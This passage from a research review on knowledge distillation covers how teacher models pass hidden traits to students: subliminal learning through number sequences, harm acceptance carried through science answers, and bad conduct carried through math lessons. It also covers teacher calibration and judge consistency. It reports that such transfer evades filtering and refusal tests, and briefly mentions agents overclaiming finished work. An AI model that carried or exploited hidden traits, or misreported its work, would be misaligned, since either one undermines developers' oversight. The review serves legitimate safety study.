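In an invented example, a model has two weights, and its number output is their sum. The teacher's trait added 0.3 to the first weight and took 0.1 from the second, so its output rose by 0.2. The student can match this by adding 0.1 to each weight. This moves its second weight away from the teacher's, but brings the student closer to the teacher overall. If the liking for cats depends on the first weight, the student has acquired a third of it. With different starting weights, the student's $J$ would differ from the teacher's, and the step could move the student toward the teacher or away from it.

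*Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that this argument covers only the first training step, but real training takes many. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, studied the later steps in a small network that recognises handwritten digits. The network had ten outputs for the digits and three extra outputs with no meaning. The teacher learned to recognise the digits. The student started from the same initial weights as the teacher and learned only to match the teacher's three extra outputs on images of random noise.

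The student nevertheless recognised 55% of digits on average, where guessing would give 10%. On 78% of its training steps, the update pointed very slightly towards better digit recognition. When the researchers removed that component, the student matched the extra outputs just as well, but its accuracy fell to 10%. The experiment tested a skill rather than aligned behaviour, but it shows how tiny changes can add up when most of them are in the same direction.

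### Must the two models be the same?

Blank and colleagues found that the cat instruction acted largely like a steering vector, a fixed list of values that researchers add to a model's internal activations to push its behaviour in some direction. When they removed this vector from the teacher while it wrote its numbers, its students gained almost no liking for cats. Training on the unaltered numbers gave the student a closely matching vector, and undoing that change removed more than half of the student's preference for cats.

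On this account, the vector has some effects that would look alike in any model, such as more talk of cats, and others specific to one model, such as slight changes in which numbers the model picks. The filter removes the talk of cats, so only a student with the same internal workings can recover the vector from the numbers.

To test this, the researchers trained students from one model family on numbers from another. Qwen2.5-7B and OLMo-3-7B each served as teacher to the other, with three animals tested in each direction. The largest rise in any of the six tests was 1.3 percentage points. Numbers from the 7B Qwen teacher also had almost no effect on Qwen2.5 students of four other sizes.

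Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, reached a different conclusion. They used small models from the Pythia and OLMo families, some of which differ only in their starting weights or in the order of their training text. They trained thousands of students on numbers and compared them with control students, whose teachers had no added preference. The table shows how many students gave the chosen animal a higher probability than any control did, and the median rise among those students:

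| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different sizes of Pythia | 18% | 1.9 |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

Every row has far more successes than chance would produce. The researchers also found transfer between OLMo models trained on different collections of text. They conclude that teacher and student need not share starting weights, training data, size or architecture.

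The two studies conflict on whether the teacher and student must be the same model. Tang and colleagues have the stronger case, because clear examples of transfer between different models are enough to refute a rule that it never happens. The studies conflict much less on how much a shared model matters. In both, a preference passes through numbers far more strongly between copies of one model than between different models.

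Their set-ups could explain much of the remaining difference. Blank and colleagues used finished chat models with seven billion parameters, put the preference in the teacher's prompt and counted the student's answers. Tang and colleagues mostly used base models with 160 million parameters, trained the preference into the teacher and measured the probability of the animal's name. They also tried many training settings. Only about one in seven of their Pythia–OLMo students beat every control, so six tests with one setting could easily miss the effect. Their strongest results between different Pythia models often came after training so long that the student had become worse at language in general, which a developer would try to avoid.

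The studies also disagree on whether the effect depends on LoRA, a common technique that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Blank and colleagues got the effect only with LoRA, but Tang and colleagues also found it when they trained all of a Pythia model's weights. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) reports that the effect weakens or disappears if the student's system prompt (its standing instructions) differs between training and testing, so a student could pass a test in one context and show the trait in another.

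Other kinds of training data may make a shared model less important. According to *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* (2026), a dataset of concise answers in ordinary language can carry biases from one model family to another, which the argument from shared weights can't explain. Tang and colleagues also tried on-policy distillation, where a preference for bears transferred in 26 of 30 pairings of different models and a shared model gave no consistent advantage.

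That signal was less hidden, however. The text never mentioned bears, but the student was still trained on the teacher's probabilities for the word "bear". When the researchers used only the teacher's most likely tokens and removed animal names from the loss, almost nothing passed from the smaller Pythia model to the larger one.

### Science answers that change how a student treats risk

A liking for cats is harmless, and few developers train models on random numbers. Tang and Yen's imprinting experiment is more realistic because it used correct answers to science questions. The three teachers were a harm-accepting version of Qwen3-32B, a harm-avoiding version and the unmodified model. The material contained no harmful requests or refusals.

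The three students had different base models from the teachers, and two of them, Ministral-8B and Granite-4.1-8B, came from other families altogether. The table shows how often each student avoided a stated risk to people when doing so would cost it its business goal:

| Student | Before training | Harm-accepting teacher | Unmodified teacher | Harm-avoiding teacher | Gap between the two modified teachers |
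|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35.3% | 31.0% | 45.6% | 58.7% | 27.7 points |
| Ministral-8B | 14.0% | 18.9% | 25.1% | 34.2% | 15.2 points |
| Granite-4.1-8B | 24.1% | 28.1% | 44.7% | 51.5% | 23.5 points |

The unmodified teacher's answers made all three students noticeably more careful. The harm-accepting teacher's students missed most of that improvement, though none became clearly worse than before. A developer who compared a student only with its earlier self would have seen nothing wrong.

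The two largest gaps, for Qwen2.5-7B and Granite, are each the highest of three training runs. The other two runs gave gaps of 18.7 and 23.2 points for Qwen2.5-7B, and 18.6 and 16.7 points for Granite. The gap was well beyond chance in every run.

The effect was weaker with a second pair of teachers, made from Mistral-Small-3.2-24B. The gaps were 13.6 points for Qwen2.5-7B, 6.0 for Ministral-8B and 0.3 for Granite. The Mistral teachers differed by 27 points in harm avoidance and the Qwen teachers by 31, so the smaller contrast probably doesn't fully explain the weaker effect. Tang and Yen did not isolate the cause. Sharing a model family with the teachers evidently wasn't enough to make the effect stronger, since Ministral learned more of the difference from the Qwen teachers than from the Mistral ones.

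The teachers' influence was also fairly specific. The students showed no consistent difference on two tests of whether they would comply with harmful requests. Some of the harm-avoiding teacher's influence was general caution, because its students also gave up their goal more often when only property was at risk.

### The 2% of tokens where the teachers part

To find out what in the answers carried the difference, Tang and Yen looked for divergence tokens, which the teacher writing the answer would choose and the other teacher would not. At each position in an answer, they gave both teachers the same preceding text and recorded each one's most likely next token. About 2% of the tokens were divergence tokens.

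Many of the divergence tokens were ordinary words, punctuation or formatting, and none of the most frequent ones related to harm. The word "how" was a divergence token in 35% of its appearances in the harm-accepting teacher's answers, and never in the other teacher's. A person reading the answers would have no reason to object to any of them.

The researchers then retrained two students on the same answers but left those tokens out of the loss. As a check, they trained others with the same number of randomly chosen tokens left out:

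| Student | Gap with all tokens | Random tokens left out | Divergence tokens left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 27.7 points | 27.1 points | 19.6 points |
| Granite-4.1-8B | 23.5 points | 26.1 points | 9.5 points |

The 2% of tokens clearly mattered far more than their number would suggest, and leaving them out did no detectable harm to the students' performance in science. But a substantial gap remained, whereas Schrodi and colleagues had largely stopped the transfer this way in earlier experiments with number sequences. A developer would also struggle to use this as a remedy, because finding the tokens requires a second version of the teacher that differs in the relevant trait.

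Tang and Yen had each of the three untrained student models paraphrase the answers, but this didn't solve the problem. In all nine combinations of rewriter and student, the student of the harm-avoiding teacher was still the more careful one. The rewriter could also add its own influence. When Qwen2.5-7B was trained on answers that Ministral-8B had rewritten, it became less careful than it had been before training, whichever teacher had written the originals.

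Students still picked up their teacher's tendency to accept or avoid harm in on-policy distillation, where the teachers wrote nothing and only scored the students' own answers. Qwen2.5-7B avoided harm in 28.4% of cases with the harm-accepting teacher and 35.8% with the harm-avoiding one. For Granite, the figures were 33.4% and 42.5%.

### What later preference training left behind

Developers usually give a model further safety training after distillation, and this might be expected to remove whatever the teacher had left. Tang and Yen trained students on 5,000 pairs of replies to favour the safer reply in each, a method called direct preference optimisation. They compared students of the harm-accepting teacher with students of the unmodified one:

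| Student | Teacher | Harm avoided before preference training | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Unmodified | 45.6% | 52.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Harm-accepting | 31.0% | 39.3% |
| Granite-4.1-8B | Unmodified | 44.7% | 72.5% |
| Granite-4.1-8B | Harm-accepting | 28.1% | 65.5% |

All four students became more careful. The difference due to the teacher shrank from 17 points to 7 for Granite, but only from 15 to 13 for Qwen2.5-7B. Pairs written specifically about trade-offs between goals and harm didn't eliminate this difference either.

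The same training made the harm-accepting teacher's students look at least as safe as the others on a standard test of harmful requests. For Qwen2.5-7B, attacks succeeded 4% of the time against the harm-accepting teacher's student and 7% of the time against the other. Someone who tested only for refusals might have concluded that the teacher's influence was gone.

### Mathematics from a badly behaved teacher

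Developers often choose a teacher for a single subject, so it matters how much of the teacher's behaviour a student can pick up from lessons in that subject alone. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, tested this with mathematics. They trained copies of Llama-3.1-8B on harmful answers about medicine or sport until they behaved badly on other subjects too, then used these copies to teach fresh copies of the original model.

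The experiment compared three training methods. One used only the teacher's written answers, one added the teacher's full probabilities for each token, and the third was on-policy distillation. The prompts either covered a broad mix of harmless topics or came from a mathematics dataset. The table shows how often the students later gave coherent answers that were unsafe, untruthful or unhelpful. The rate was 6.7% for the original model and 83.3% for the teachers.

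| Training method | Mixed topics | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's text only | 57.6% | 25.6% |
| Teacher's text and probabilities | 71.5% | 31.8% |
| On-policy distillation | 67.2% | 24.5% |

Training on mathematics passed on much less bad conduct than training on mixed topics, even with six times as many examples, but it still roughly quadrupled the original rate of bad conduct. The differences between methods in the mathematics column are too small to interpret, because the researchers report 31.8% here and 28.0% elsewhere for what appears to be the same test. On mixed topics, on-policy distillation clearly passed on more bad conduct than training on the teacher's text did, although the student never read anything the teacher had written.

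Askin and colleagues also used the dataset's own correct solutions as the text, so that the teacher supplied only probabilities. The rate was still 21.8%. In another test, with Qwen3-14B, changing the model that wrote the answers lowered the student's average rate only from 52.8% to 51.7%. Changing the model that supplied the probabilities, with the text held fixed, lowered it to 12.8%. The subject of the lessons seems to control how much conduct the student picks up, and the teacher determines what kind.

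These students all started from the same model as their teachers, so the figures probably show something near the worst case. Even then, how much a student picks up varies with the model. *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* describes students trained on answers to harmless prompts from teachers whose refusals had been weakened. When attacks on a Llama-2 teacher succeeded 45% of the time, attacks on its student succeeded only 5% of the time. The student's rate rose to 25% when the teacher's reached 94%. Qwen2.5 had no comparable safe range, since a teacher at 23% produced a student at 12%, and one at 92% produced a student at 60%.

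### Mistakes pass more readily than correct answers

Teachers also make mistakes, which anyone with the correct answers can identify. In *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks*, Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2026) tested whether students copy these mistakes as readily as correct answers. They measured how often student and teacher gave the same answer, separately for questions the teacher got right and wrong. They then subtracted the agreement found in control networks, which had either no teacher or a dummy teacher that gave every answer the same probability.

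In one test, a network learned to classify photographs from a teacher of the same design, which misclassified about 36% of the test images. When the teacher's signal made up 90% of the loss, the student's agreement with the teacher's wrong answers was about 12 percentage points higher than in the best control, a far larger increase than for the teacher's right answers. The same imbalance appeared across image, sound and text networks wherever the student had clearly taken on the teacher's way of answering, and it grew as the teacher's share of the loss increased.

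Some imbalance is to be expected, because accurate networks tend to agree anyway when the teacher is right, which leaves far more room for agreement to rise on the teacher's mistakes. But the students did still copy those mistakes, and students of the dummy teacher were often the most accurate.

In other cases, the student hardly resembled its teacher more than the controls did, and there was no clear imbalance. The experiments measured skill in small networks. If conduct works the same way, a student that already behaves well would gain little from a teacher's good habits and could lose more from its bad ones.

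### What this means for choosing a teacher

A developer choosing a model to teach mathematics to another model should check its behaviour as well as its mathematics. Testing whether it refuses harmful requests is not enough, because Tang and Yen's harm-accepting teacher complied with such requests about as rarely as the unmodified model did. The two models behaved differently when a goal conflicted with someone's safety, so the tests need to include such conflicts.

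Testing a teacher for bias doesn't show how much of that bias a student will pick up. Tang and colleagues trained teachers on documents that expressed a preference either at the beginning or at the end. The teachers were about equally biased, but when the preference had come at the beginning, their students picked up much less of it. A more direct check is to train a small student with each candidate teacher, using the same questions, and compare how the students behave.

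Similarity between teacher and student helps the student learn, but it also makes unwanted traits easier to pass on. One of the most compatible teachers for on-policy distillation was a copy of the student with extra reinforcement learning, and subliminal learning is strongest between copies of the same model. If the extra training taught that copy to cut corners as well as to solve problems, the student could learn both. An unrelated teacher may reduce this risk, but it may also teach less, and Granite's 23.5-point gap came from a teacher in another family.

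A student's closeness to its teacher can help the developer if the teacher behaves well. Askin and colleagues gave students that had learned to behave badly a well-behaved teacher from the same original model. On harmless prompts, all three training methods returned the students' behaviour close to where it had started.

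## Do the teacher's probabilities matter more than its answers?

A teacher's probabilities often matter more than its answers when the student learns directly from those probabilities. In experiments with image classifiers, teachers with more realistic probabilities often produced better students than teachers that gave the right answer more often. The question is harder for language models, because many students see only the teacher's text. The experiments also all measured skill rather than conduct, and it isn't always clear what the right probabilities for conduct would be.

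If a well-calibrated teacher gives a probability of 70% to each of 100 answers, about 70 of them will be right. Accuracy depends only on which answer gets the highest probability, so two teachers can be equally accurate but very differently calibrated.

### Why true probabilities are useful

Suppose the correct answer to a type of question is "yes" 70% of the time, and nothing in the question shows which cases are the exceptions. A student that trains on ten ordinary labels, each either "yes" or "no", might easily see nine "yes" answers, or five, and learn the wrong proportion. A teacher that assigns "yes" a probability of 70% gives the student the correct proportion with every example.

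Menon, Rawat and colleagues (2021), in *A Statistical Perspective on Distillation*, made this argument precise. Let $p^*(x)$ be the true probabilities of the possible answers to question $x$, and let $\ell(f(x))$ list the loss that student $f$ would receive if each answer turned out to be correct. Training should reduce the student's average loss over all questions:

$$R(f)=\mathbb{E}_x\big[p^*(x)^{\top}\ell(f(x))\big]$$

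Ordinary training estimates this average from one observed label $y$ per question. A teacher that reports $p^*$ replaces that label with the weighted average inside the brackets. Both estimates are right on average, but they differ in variance. The variance of the loss from a single label splits into two parts:

$$\operatorname{Var}[\ell_y]=\operatorname{Var}_x\big[p^{*\top}\ell\big]+\mathbb{E}_x\big[\operatorname{Var}_{y\mid x}(\ell_y)\big]$$

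The last term comes from the luck of which label turned up. A teacher with the true probabilities removes it without adding any bias.

In the example, a student that gives "yes" a probability of 70% has a loss of 0.36 when the label is "yes" and 1.20 when it is "no". The average loss is 0.61 and the variance is 0.15. When the student learns from the teacher's probability of 70% instead of a single label, the loss is 0.61 every time.

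Now take a teacher that gives "yes" 99%. It picks the same answer, so its accuracy is the same, but its distance from the true probabilities is

$$0.7\ln\frac{0.7}{0.99}+0.3\ln\frac{0.3}{0.01}\approx 0.78$$

nats, the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms. The student's loss is again steady, but at 0.37 instead of 0.61, and training will push a student that already had the right probability towards 99%.

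For an imperfect teacher with probabilities $p_t$, Menon and colleagues prove a limit on how far the estimated loss $\tilde R$ can be from the true one:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\tilde R-R)^2\big]\le\frac{1}{N}\operatorname{Var}\big[p_t^{\top}\ell\big]+\big(c\,\mathbb{E}\lVert p_t-p^*\rVert\big)^2$$

where $c$ is a constant. The first term shrinks as the number of examples, $N$, grows. The second is the teacher's bias, and more examples don't reduce it. In the invented case, just three ordinary labels would typically give a better estimate of the loss than the 99% teacher does.

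Reliable labels can offset part of the bias. If the labels and the 99% teacher have equal weight in the loss, the student ends up at about 85%. Fang and colleagues recommend setting the teacher's weight for each question according to how trustworthy the teacher is on that question.

The formula gives only an upper limit, so a teacher with poor probabilities won't necessarily produce a poor student. *Knowledge Distillation Based on Transformed Teacher Matching* (2024) also argues that a steadier estimate of the loss doesn't by itself explain why the student gets more answers right.

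### Teachers with equal accuracy

Menon and colleagues tested this on an artificial task whose true probabilities were known. They trained students with teachers that all chose the same answers but gave different probabilities. Some teachers exaggerated the probabilities, turning a true 70% into about 95%, and others flattened the same 70% to barely over 50%. The teacher that gave the true probabilities produced the most accurate student.

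They also trained image classifiers with between 8 and 56 layers on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, and used each to teach an eight-layer student. The teachers' accuracy kept rising with depth, but their probabilities got worse beyond 14 layers, and the 14-layer teacher produced the best student. This fits Mirzadeh and colleagues' suggestion that large teachers help less partly because their probabilities concentrate too much on one answer. In this experiment, that effect is hard to separate from the effect of deeper teachers being harder to imitate, although the general pattern held with 14- and 20-layer students.

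*The Role of Teacher Calibration in Knowledge Distillation* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2025) compared 17 teachers on the same photographs. It measured calibration error across all the categories, including the ones each teacher ranked low. For one student, the teacher's calibration error accounted for 92% of the variation in the student's accuracy, and the teacher's accuracy accounted for 68%. For a second student, the figures were 90% and 56%. These are correlations, and the teachers also differed in size and design, so something other than calibration could have helped the students.

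### Recalibrating a teacher

Kim and colleagues therefore changed the calibration of individual teachers. They softened each teacher's probabilities with a temperature of 1.5, which leaves its answers the same. The table shows the accuracy of some of the students:

| Images | Teacher and student | No teacher | Original teacher | Softened teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | ResNet34, ResNet18 | 69.75 | 70.66 | 71.60 |
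| ImageNet | ResNet50, MobileNet-V1 | 68.87 | 68.58 | 71.55 |
| CIFAR-100 | VGG13, MobileNet-V2 | 64.60 | 65.07 | 67.24 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet32x4, ShuffleNet-V2 | 71.82 | 76.15 | 75.99 |

In the second row, the original teacher was slightly worse than no teacher, and softening it turned that loss into a gain of almost three points. The last row is the only one of 11 CIFAR-100 pairs in which softening made the student worse. Most of the other CIFAR-100 gains were under one point. *Rethinking the Knowledge Distillation From the Perspective of Model Calibration* (Yang and Song, 2021) had earlier found improvements in eight of nine pairs on CIFAR-10, all under half a point.

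Kim and colleagues argue that an overconfident teacher mostly repeats the label. If half of its distribution only repeats the label, then with a 90% weight on the teacher, only 45% of the student's training signal is new.

But one of their results doesn't fit the claim that calibration error is what matters. When they softened a ResNet32x4 teacher, its overconfidence fell from 9.3 to 1.2 percentage points, but it became underconfident on other answers. Its calibration error, by the measure used to compare the 17 teachers, rose from 0.081 to 0.131, yet its student improved by about a point. Kim and colleagues suggest that an underconfident teacher balances the training labels, which in effect assign 100% probability to one answer. If so, the best teacher for a student that also learns from labels may be slightly underconfident, while a student without labels would need a better-calibrated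 teacher.

The students in the two pairs examined also became less overconfident. However, *Foundations of Reliable Inference* (2026) warns that distillation can transfer a teacher's accuracy without its calibration. In *Beyond Dark Knowledge* (2026), students learned both accuracy and calibration from strong, well-calibrated teachers, but they trained on blended pairs of images, which can improve calibration on its own.

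### Bayesian teachers

Softening makes a teacher less confident about everything, whereas a Bayesian neural network can be less confident just on the inputs where its prediction is uncertain. It has a range of plausible weights rather than one fixed set, and it answers by averaging the predictions of several networks drawn from that range. The average is less confident where those networks disagree.

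Morad, Shlezinger and Eldar (2026), in *SGD-Based Knowledge Distillation with Bayesian Teachers*, tested two kinds. One was Bayesian from the start of training. The other was an ordinary finished network that the researchers converted with a Laplace approximation, which places a bell curve around its weights. The table gives the accuracy of teacher and student for three of their 12 pairs on CIFAR-100, with the teacher's score first:

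| Teacher and student | Ordinary | Laplace | Bayesian from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, WRN-16-2 | 75.4, 69.4 | 74.8, 72.5 | 75.7, 73.6 |
| VGG-13, WRN-40-1 | 74.5, 67.9 | 74.0, 70.9 | 74.7, 71.4 |
| ResNet-50, ResNet-34 | 75.4, 76.8 | 74.8, 76.2 | 75.7, 77.6 |

The teachers that were Bayesian from the start produced better students in all 12 pairs, by 0.8 to 4.3 points, but they were also more accurate than the ordinary teachers. The Laplace teachers are better evidence that the probabilities matter. Each was about half a point less accurate than the network it came from, but their students did better in 11 of the 12 pairs, although some of those gains were tiny.

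Morad and colleagues also explain why training should be steadier with accurate probabilities. Once a student has learned the true probabilities, training on a teacher that outputs them no longer changes the student on any example, while ordinary labels keep pushing it one way or the other. Their analysis of imperfect teachers assumes errors that average out to zero, so it doesn't cover a teacher that is consistently overconfident.

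Training a teacher specifically to have better probabilities doesn't always produce a better student. Teachers trained with squared error, a method intended to bring their probabilities closer to the true ones, produced worse students in all six pairs where teacher and student had similar designs. One of those teachers was 1.3 points more accurate than the ordinary version, but its student was 0.9 points less accurate.

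### The puzzle of label smoothing

Label smoothing seems to contradict the case for calibration. It takes a little probability from the correct label and spreads it equally across all possible labels. With four categories and 10% smoothing, a picture of a cat gets a training target of 92.5% cat and 2.5% each for fox, dog and rabbit. This usually makes a network less overconfident. Yet Müller, Kornblith and Hinton reported in 2019 that networks trained this way made worse teachers, even when they were more accurate.

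The explanation is probably that smoothing removes the teacher's information about the wrong answers. Suppose the probabilities in Fang and colleagues' cat example (72% cat, 20% fox, 6% dog and 2% rabbit) are the true ones. A teacher that gives cat 72% and divides the rest equally has the right confidence in its top answer, but its probabilities don't show the student that fox is more likely than dog or rabbit. It is about 0.10 nats from the true distribution. Menon and colleagues' argument concerns the distance from the whole distribution, so the result is evidence against judging teachers by the calibration of their top answers, but not against the argument.

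Large teachers may have a similar fault without smoothing. Li, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Dark Knowledge under Various Teacher Capacities and Addressing Capacity Mismatch*, found that larger image classifiers give the wrong categories more nearly equal probabilities. They attribute this to large networks grouping pictures of the same category more tightly and moving the groups further apart, so that a cat is about equally far from every other category. Large and small teachers still ranked the wrong categories in broadly similar orders, so the information seems to survive in a large teacher, but in differences too small for the student to learn from easily. They propose widening those differences, for example by using one temperature for the correct category and another for the rest.

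A teacher can also be perfectly calibrated and have almost nothing to teach. If "yes" is correct for 70% of questions, a teacher that always gives "yes" a 70% probability will pass any calibration test, even if a better teacher could tell most of the "yes" questions from the "no" questions. A developer comparing teachers should therefore also look at log loss, the average penalty for giving the correct answer a low probability. Log loss accounts for both calibration and the ability to tell cases apart.

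### What changes with language models

A language model's overconfidence can pass to its student too. *Task-Specific Knowledge Distillation via Intermediate Probes* (2026) compares the probabilities in a teacher's normal output on multiple-choice questions with those from a probe, a small network trained to predict the answer from the teacher's internal activations.

| Source of the probabilities | Average confidence | Accuracy |
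|---|---|---|
| Teacher's output | 74.5% | 44.7% |
| Student trained on the output | 48% | 26.6% |
| Probe | 52% | 50.3% |
| Student trained on the probe | 35.5% | 29.4% |

The probe's student was more accurate and much less overconfident. But the probe was also more accurate than the teacher's output, so its better calibration may not be why its student scored higher.

A developer can also try to ignore a teacher when it is unsure. The method in *Distilling What Matters* (2026) suppresses training updates when the teacher is less certain than the student, and it improved results across eight pairs of language models. This can filter out the teacher's uncertain errors but not its confident ones, which are more harmful in Menon and colleagues' analysis.

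Many students are trained only on the teacher's text, not its probabilities. If the 70% teacher writes one answer to each question, the student learns from single "yes" or "no" labels, with all their variance. Several answers per question would reduce that variance. *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?* (2026) proves for linear regression, a much simpler kind of model, that the variance falls in proportion to the number of answers averaged. More answers would not remove the 99% teacher's bias, since 99 of every 100 would be "yes".

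If the developer keeps only each teacher's most probable answer, both teachers write "yes" every time, and the well-calibrated teacher's student learns to be as overconfident as the other teacher's. The student can then learn the teacher's uncertainty only if the text expresses it, for example by saying that the answer is probably yes but that about three cases in ten are exceptions.

### When the probabilities favour wrong answers

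In long answers, a teacher's probabilities may be a poor guide to which answer is correct. In *Distillation Traps and Guards*, Zhan, Jing and colleagues (2026) had student models write 16 answers to each question and checked whether on-policy distillation would favour the correct ones. With Qwen3-8B as the teacher, the training signal favoured a wrong answer over a correct one for 36% of prompts in a mathematics set and 60% in a set of difficult knowledge questions. With a teacher four times the size, the first figure hardly changed and the second rose to 66%.

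The researchers then retrained Qwen3-8B in two ways, rewarding one version for staying close to a smaller model and the other for moving away from it. They call this calibration, but it doesn't involve matching probabilities to results, which is what the term usually means. The two versions scored almost the same on the mathematics problems, 66.3% and 65.1%, but their students scored 61.5% and 21.5% respectively. Because the retraining changed how close the teacher was to small models, this is further evidence that compatibility matters. It doesn't show how much calibration in the usual sense matters for language models.

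Zhan and colleagues also suggest how later training might make a teacher overconfident. Reinforcement learning with checkable answers typically gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong one or for "I don't know". A model with a 30% chance of being right therefore scores higher on average by guessing. The researchers suspect that distillation passes this habit to the student, which then invents facts instead of admitting uncertainty. Students of the teacher they had deliberately made hard to learn from did invent facts, but the researchers didn't test whether the reward for guessing was the cause.

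### Calibration when people disagree

All of this assumes that each question has a true distribution of answers. A teacher can reasonably give "no" a probability close to 100% for the user who asks about doubling a blood-pressure tablet. The right probability is harder to determine when a parent asks an assistant for help reading a 15-year-old's private messages.

One possible target for the teacher's probabilities is the share of people who would approve, but that share depends on whom the developer asks. If half the raters come from a community where everyone approves and half from one where 40% do, the overall share is 70%, which describes neither community. A teacher that is perfectly calibrated to one group of raters can be badly calibrated to another, so choosing the raters is a decision about values.

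A teacher might also give 70% because it doesn't know what people think. The student can't tell from the number alone whether people disagree or the teacher is unsure, so it may learn a disagreement that doesn't exist. Menon and colleagues say that a teacher's probabilities should mainly reflect real variation in the answers, not the teacher's own ignorance.

Testing this kind of calibration on average takes far fewer human judgments than testing it question by question. A developer could take 200 questions to which the teacher gives 70%, ask one person about each, and expect the share who approve to be within about six points of 70% if the teacher is right. But a teacher that gives 70% to everything could pass this test. The developer would need to ask many people about the parent's request to find out whether they are divided on it.

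Even a perfectly calibrated teacher could produce bad conduct if the student uses the teacher's probabilities as the rates at which it acts. A student that learned the 70% figure this way would help seven parents in ten and refuse the other three, and none of them could see why. If one rater in 20 would accept "Yes, take both" as an answer about the tablets, a student calibrated to the raters would give that advice to one user in 20.

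Calibration is therefore better suited to judging an answer than to choosing what to say. A developer could use a calibrated teacher to estimate how many people would object to an answer, and decide separately how much objection should lead the student to refuse or ask the user for more information.

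## How much does it matter that the teacher is consistent?

A teacher's consistency matters less than the kind of mistake it makes. A student with enough examples can largely overcome random mistakes, but it will learn a mistake that the teacher makes every time. "Consistent" can mean that a teacher gives the same verdict when asked the same question twice, that its verdict stays the same when an irrelevant detail of the question changes, that it acts in line with what it says, or that several teachers agree with one another. Most of the evidence on conduct comes from measuring how consistent teachers are, not from training students on their verdicts.

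### Consistency in image classifiers

*Knowledge distillation: A good teacher is patient and consistent* (2021), by Beyer, Zhai and colleagues, uses "consistent" to mean that teacher and student are given exactly the same version of each picture. Developers usually train image classifiers on random crops so that the network doesn't just memorise the pictures. To save computing power, they often run the teacher once on each picture, store its probabilities and reuse them for every crop. A student might then be given a crop showing only the leaves in a photograph of a rose, yet have to match probabilities the teacher produced from an image that included the flower. If the teacher is run on the same crop, its probabilities reflect how little the leaves show.

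Beyer and colleagues compared these arrangements by distilling a large network into one that needs about a tenth of the computation. On a set of 1,020 flower photographs, students trained on stored probabilities matched them closely in training but did worse on new pictures than students given the same view of each picture as the teacher. On ImageNet, the student trained on stored probabilities began to overfit after 600 passes through the data. The best method also gave both networks the same blends of paired pictures. After very long training (the "patient" part), its student scored 82.3%, close to the teacher's 83.0%.

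The result is about how developers prepare images, so it doesn't show that a teacher needs steady opinions. It also has little bearing on language models, where the student normally reads the same text as the teacher. Busbridge and colleagues note that their experiments were automatically consistent in this way.

### Random mistakes and systematic ones

Suppose an assistant receives five kinds of request in equal numbers, one of them about medicines. For each kind, the right choice is either always to help or always to refuse. Two teachers each label 1,000 requests and get 20% wrong. One makes its mistakes at random, while the other mislabels every request about medicines and no others.

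| | Random mistakes | Mistakes only on medicines |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Correct labels on medicines | About 160 of 200 | 0 of 200 |
| Kinds of request where most labels are right | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Chance of the same label if asked again | 68% | 100% |

A student that learns the most common label for each kind of request will get everything right from the first teacher, given enough labels. With five labels for a kind, the majority would be wrong about 6% of the time, and with 25, about once in 2,700. More labels from the second teacher only increase the student's confidence in the wrong label.

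Random mistakes don't average out completely, because a student that reproduces the first teacher's mix of labels will still mishandle one request in five.

Much the same happens when a teacher compares answers and its preferences train a reward model. The usual assumption, known as the Bradley–Terry model, is that the chance of preferring answer A to answer B depends on their rewards:

$$P(A\succ B)=\frac{\exp(r_A)}{\exp(r_A)+\exp(r_B)}$$

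If the teacher reverses a share $\varepsilon$ of its preferences at random, the observed chance becomes

$$\tilde P=\varepsilon+(1-2\varepsilon)P$$

Suppose a reliable teacher prefers the better answer 95% of the time. If 20% of its preferences are reversed at random, that figure falls to 77%, and the difference in reward between the better and worse answers shrinks from 2.9 to 1.2, which still favours the better answer. If the teacher instead always reverses its preference on questions about medicines, the difference on those questions becomes −2.9, and training pushes the student towards the worse answer as strongly as it should have pushed towards the better one.

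Robotics researchers can study such mistakes directly because they often use a scripted teacher, a program that compares two short stretches of a robot's behaviour using a true reward hidden from the robot. In *Residual Reward Models*, Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025) started with a rough reward, such as how close a robot arm is to its target, and used the teacher's preferences only to correct it. They report that the rough reward steadied learning when the preferences were noisy. Their method also coped with a starting reward that pointed the wrong way, a systematic mistake, because the teacher's preferences contradicted that reward. These experiments test skill, whereas a developer teaching conduct has no hidden true reward and would need some other check on the teacher, such as human verdicts on a sample of each kind of request.

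### How often judges contradict themselves

Model judges sometimes give different verdicts on identical material. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro compared two models' answers to 50 prompts, ten times each, at a temperature of zero, a setting meant to make its output as repeatable as possible. On 40 prompts, it gave the same verdict all ten times. On the other ten, any two runs disagreed about a third of the time. The overall winner was the same in every run, so the instability affected only close calls.

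A judge of conduct was more consistent in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026). Claude Opus 4.8 read reports by AI agents that had left a review unfinished, and decided whether each agent admitted this, failed to mention it or claimed to have finished. It judged each of 774 cases eight times, and gave the same verdict all eight times in 91.1% of them. In most of the other cases, its verdicts were split between failing to mention it and claiming to have finished, a distinction that people might also find hard to make.

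A judge's consistency also depends on its temperature setting. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) cites earlier work in which judges repeated their verdicts more than 95% of the time at a temperature of zero, but as little as 70% of the time at a temperature of one. A developer can easily reduce this kind of inconsistency by asking the judge several times and taking the majority verdict.

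### When an irrelevant detail changes the verdict

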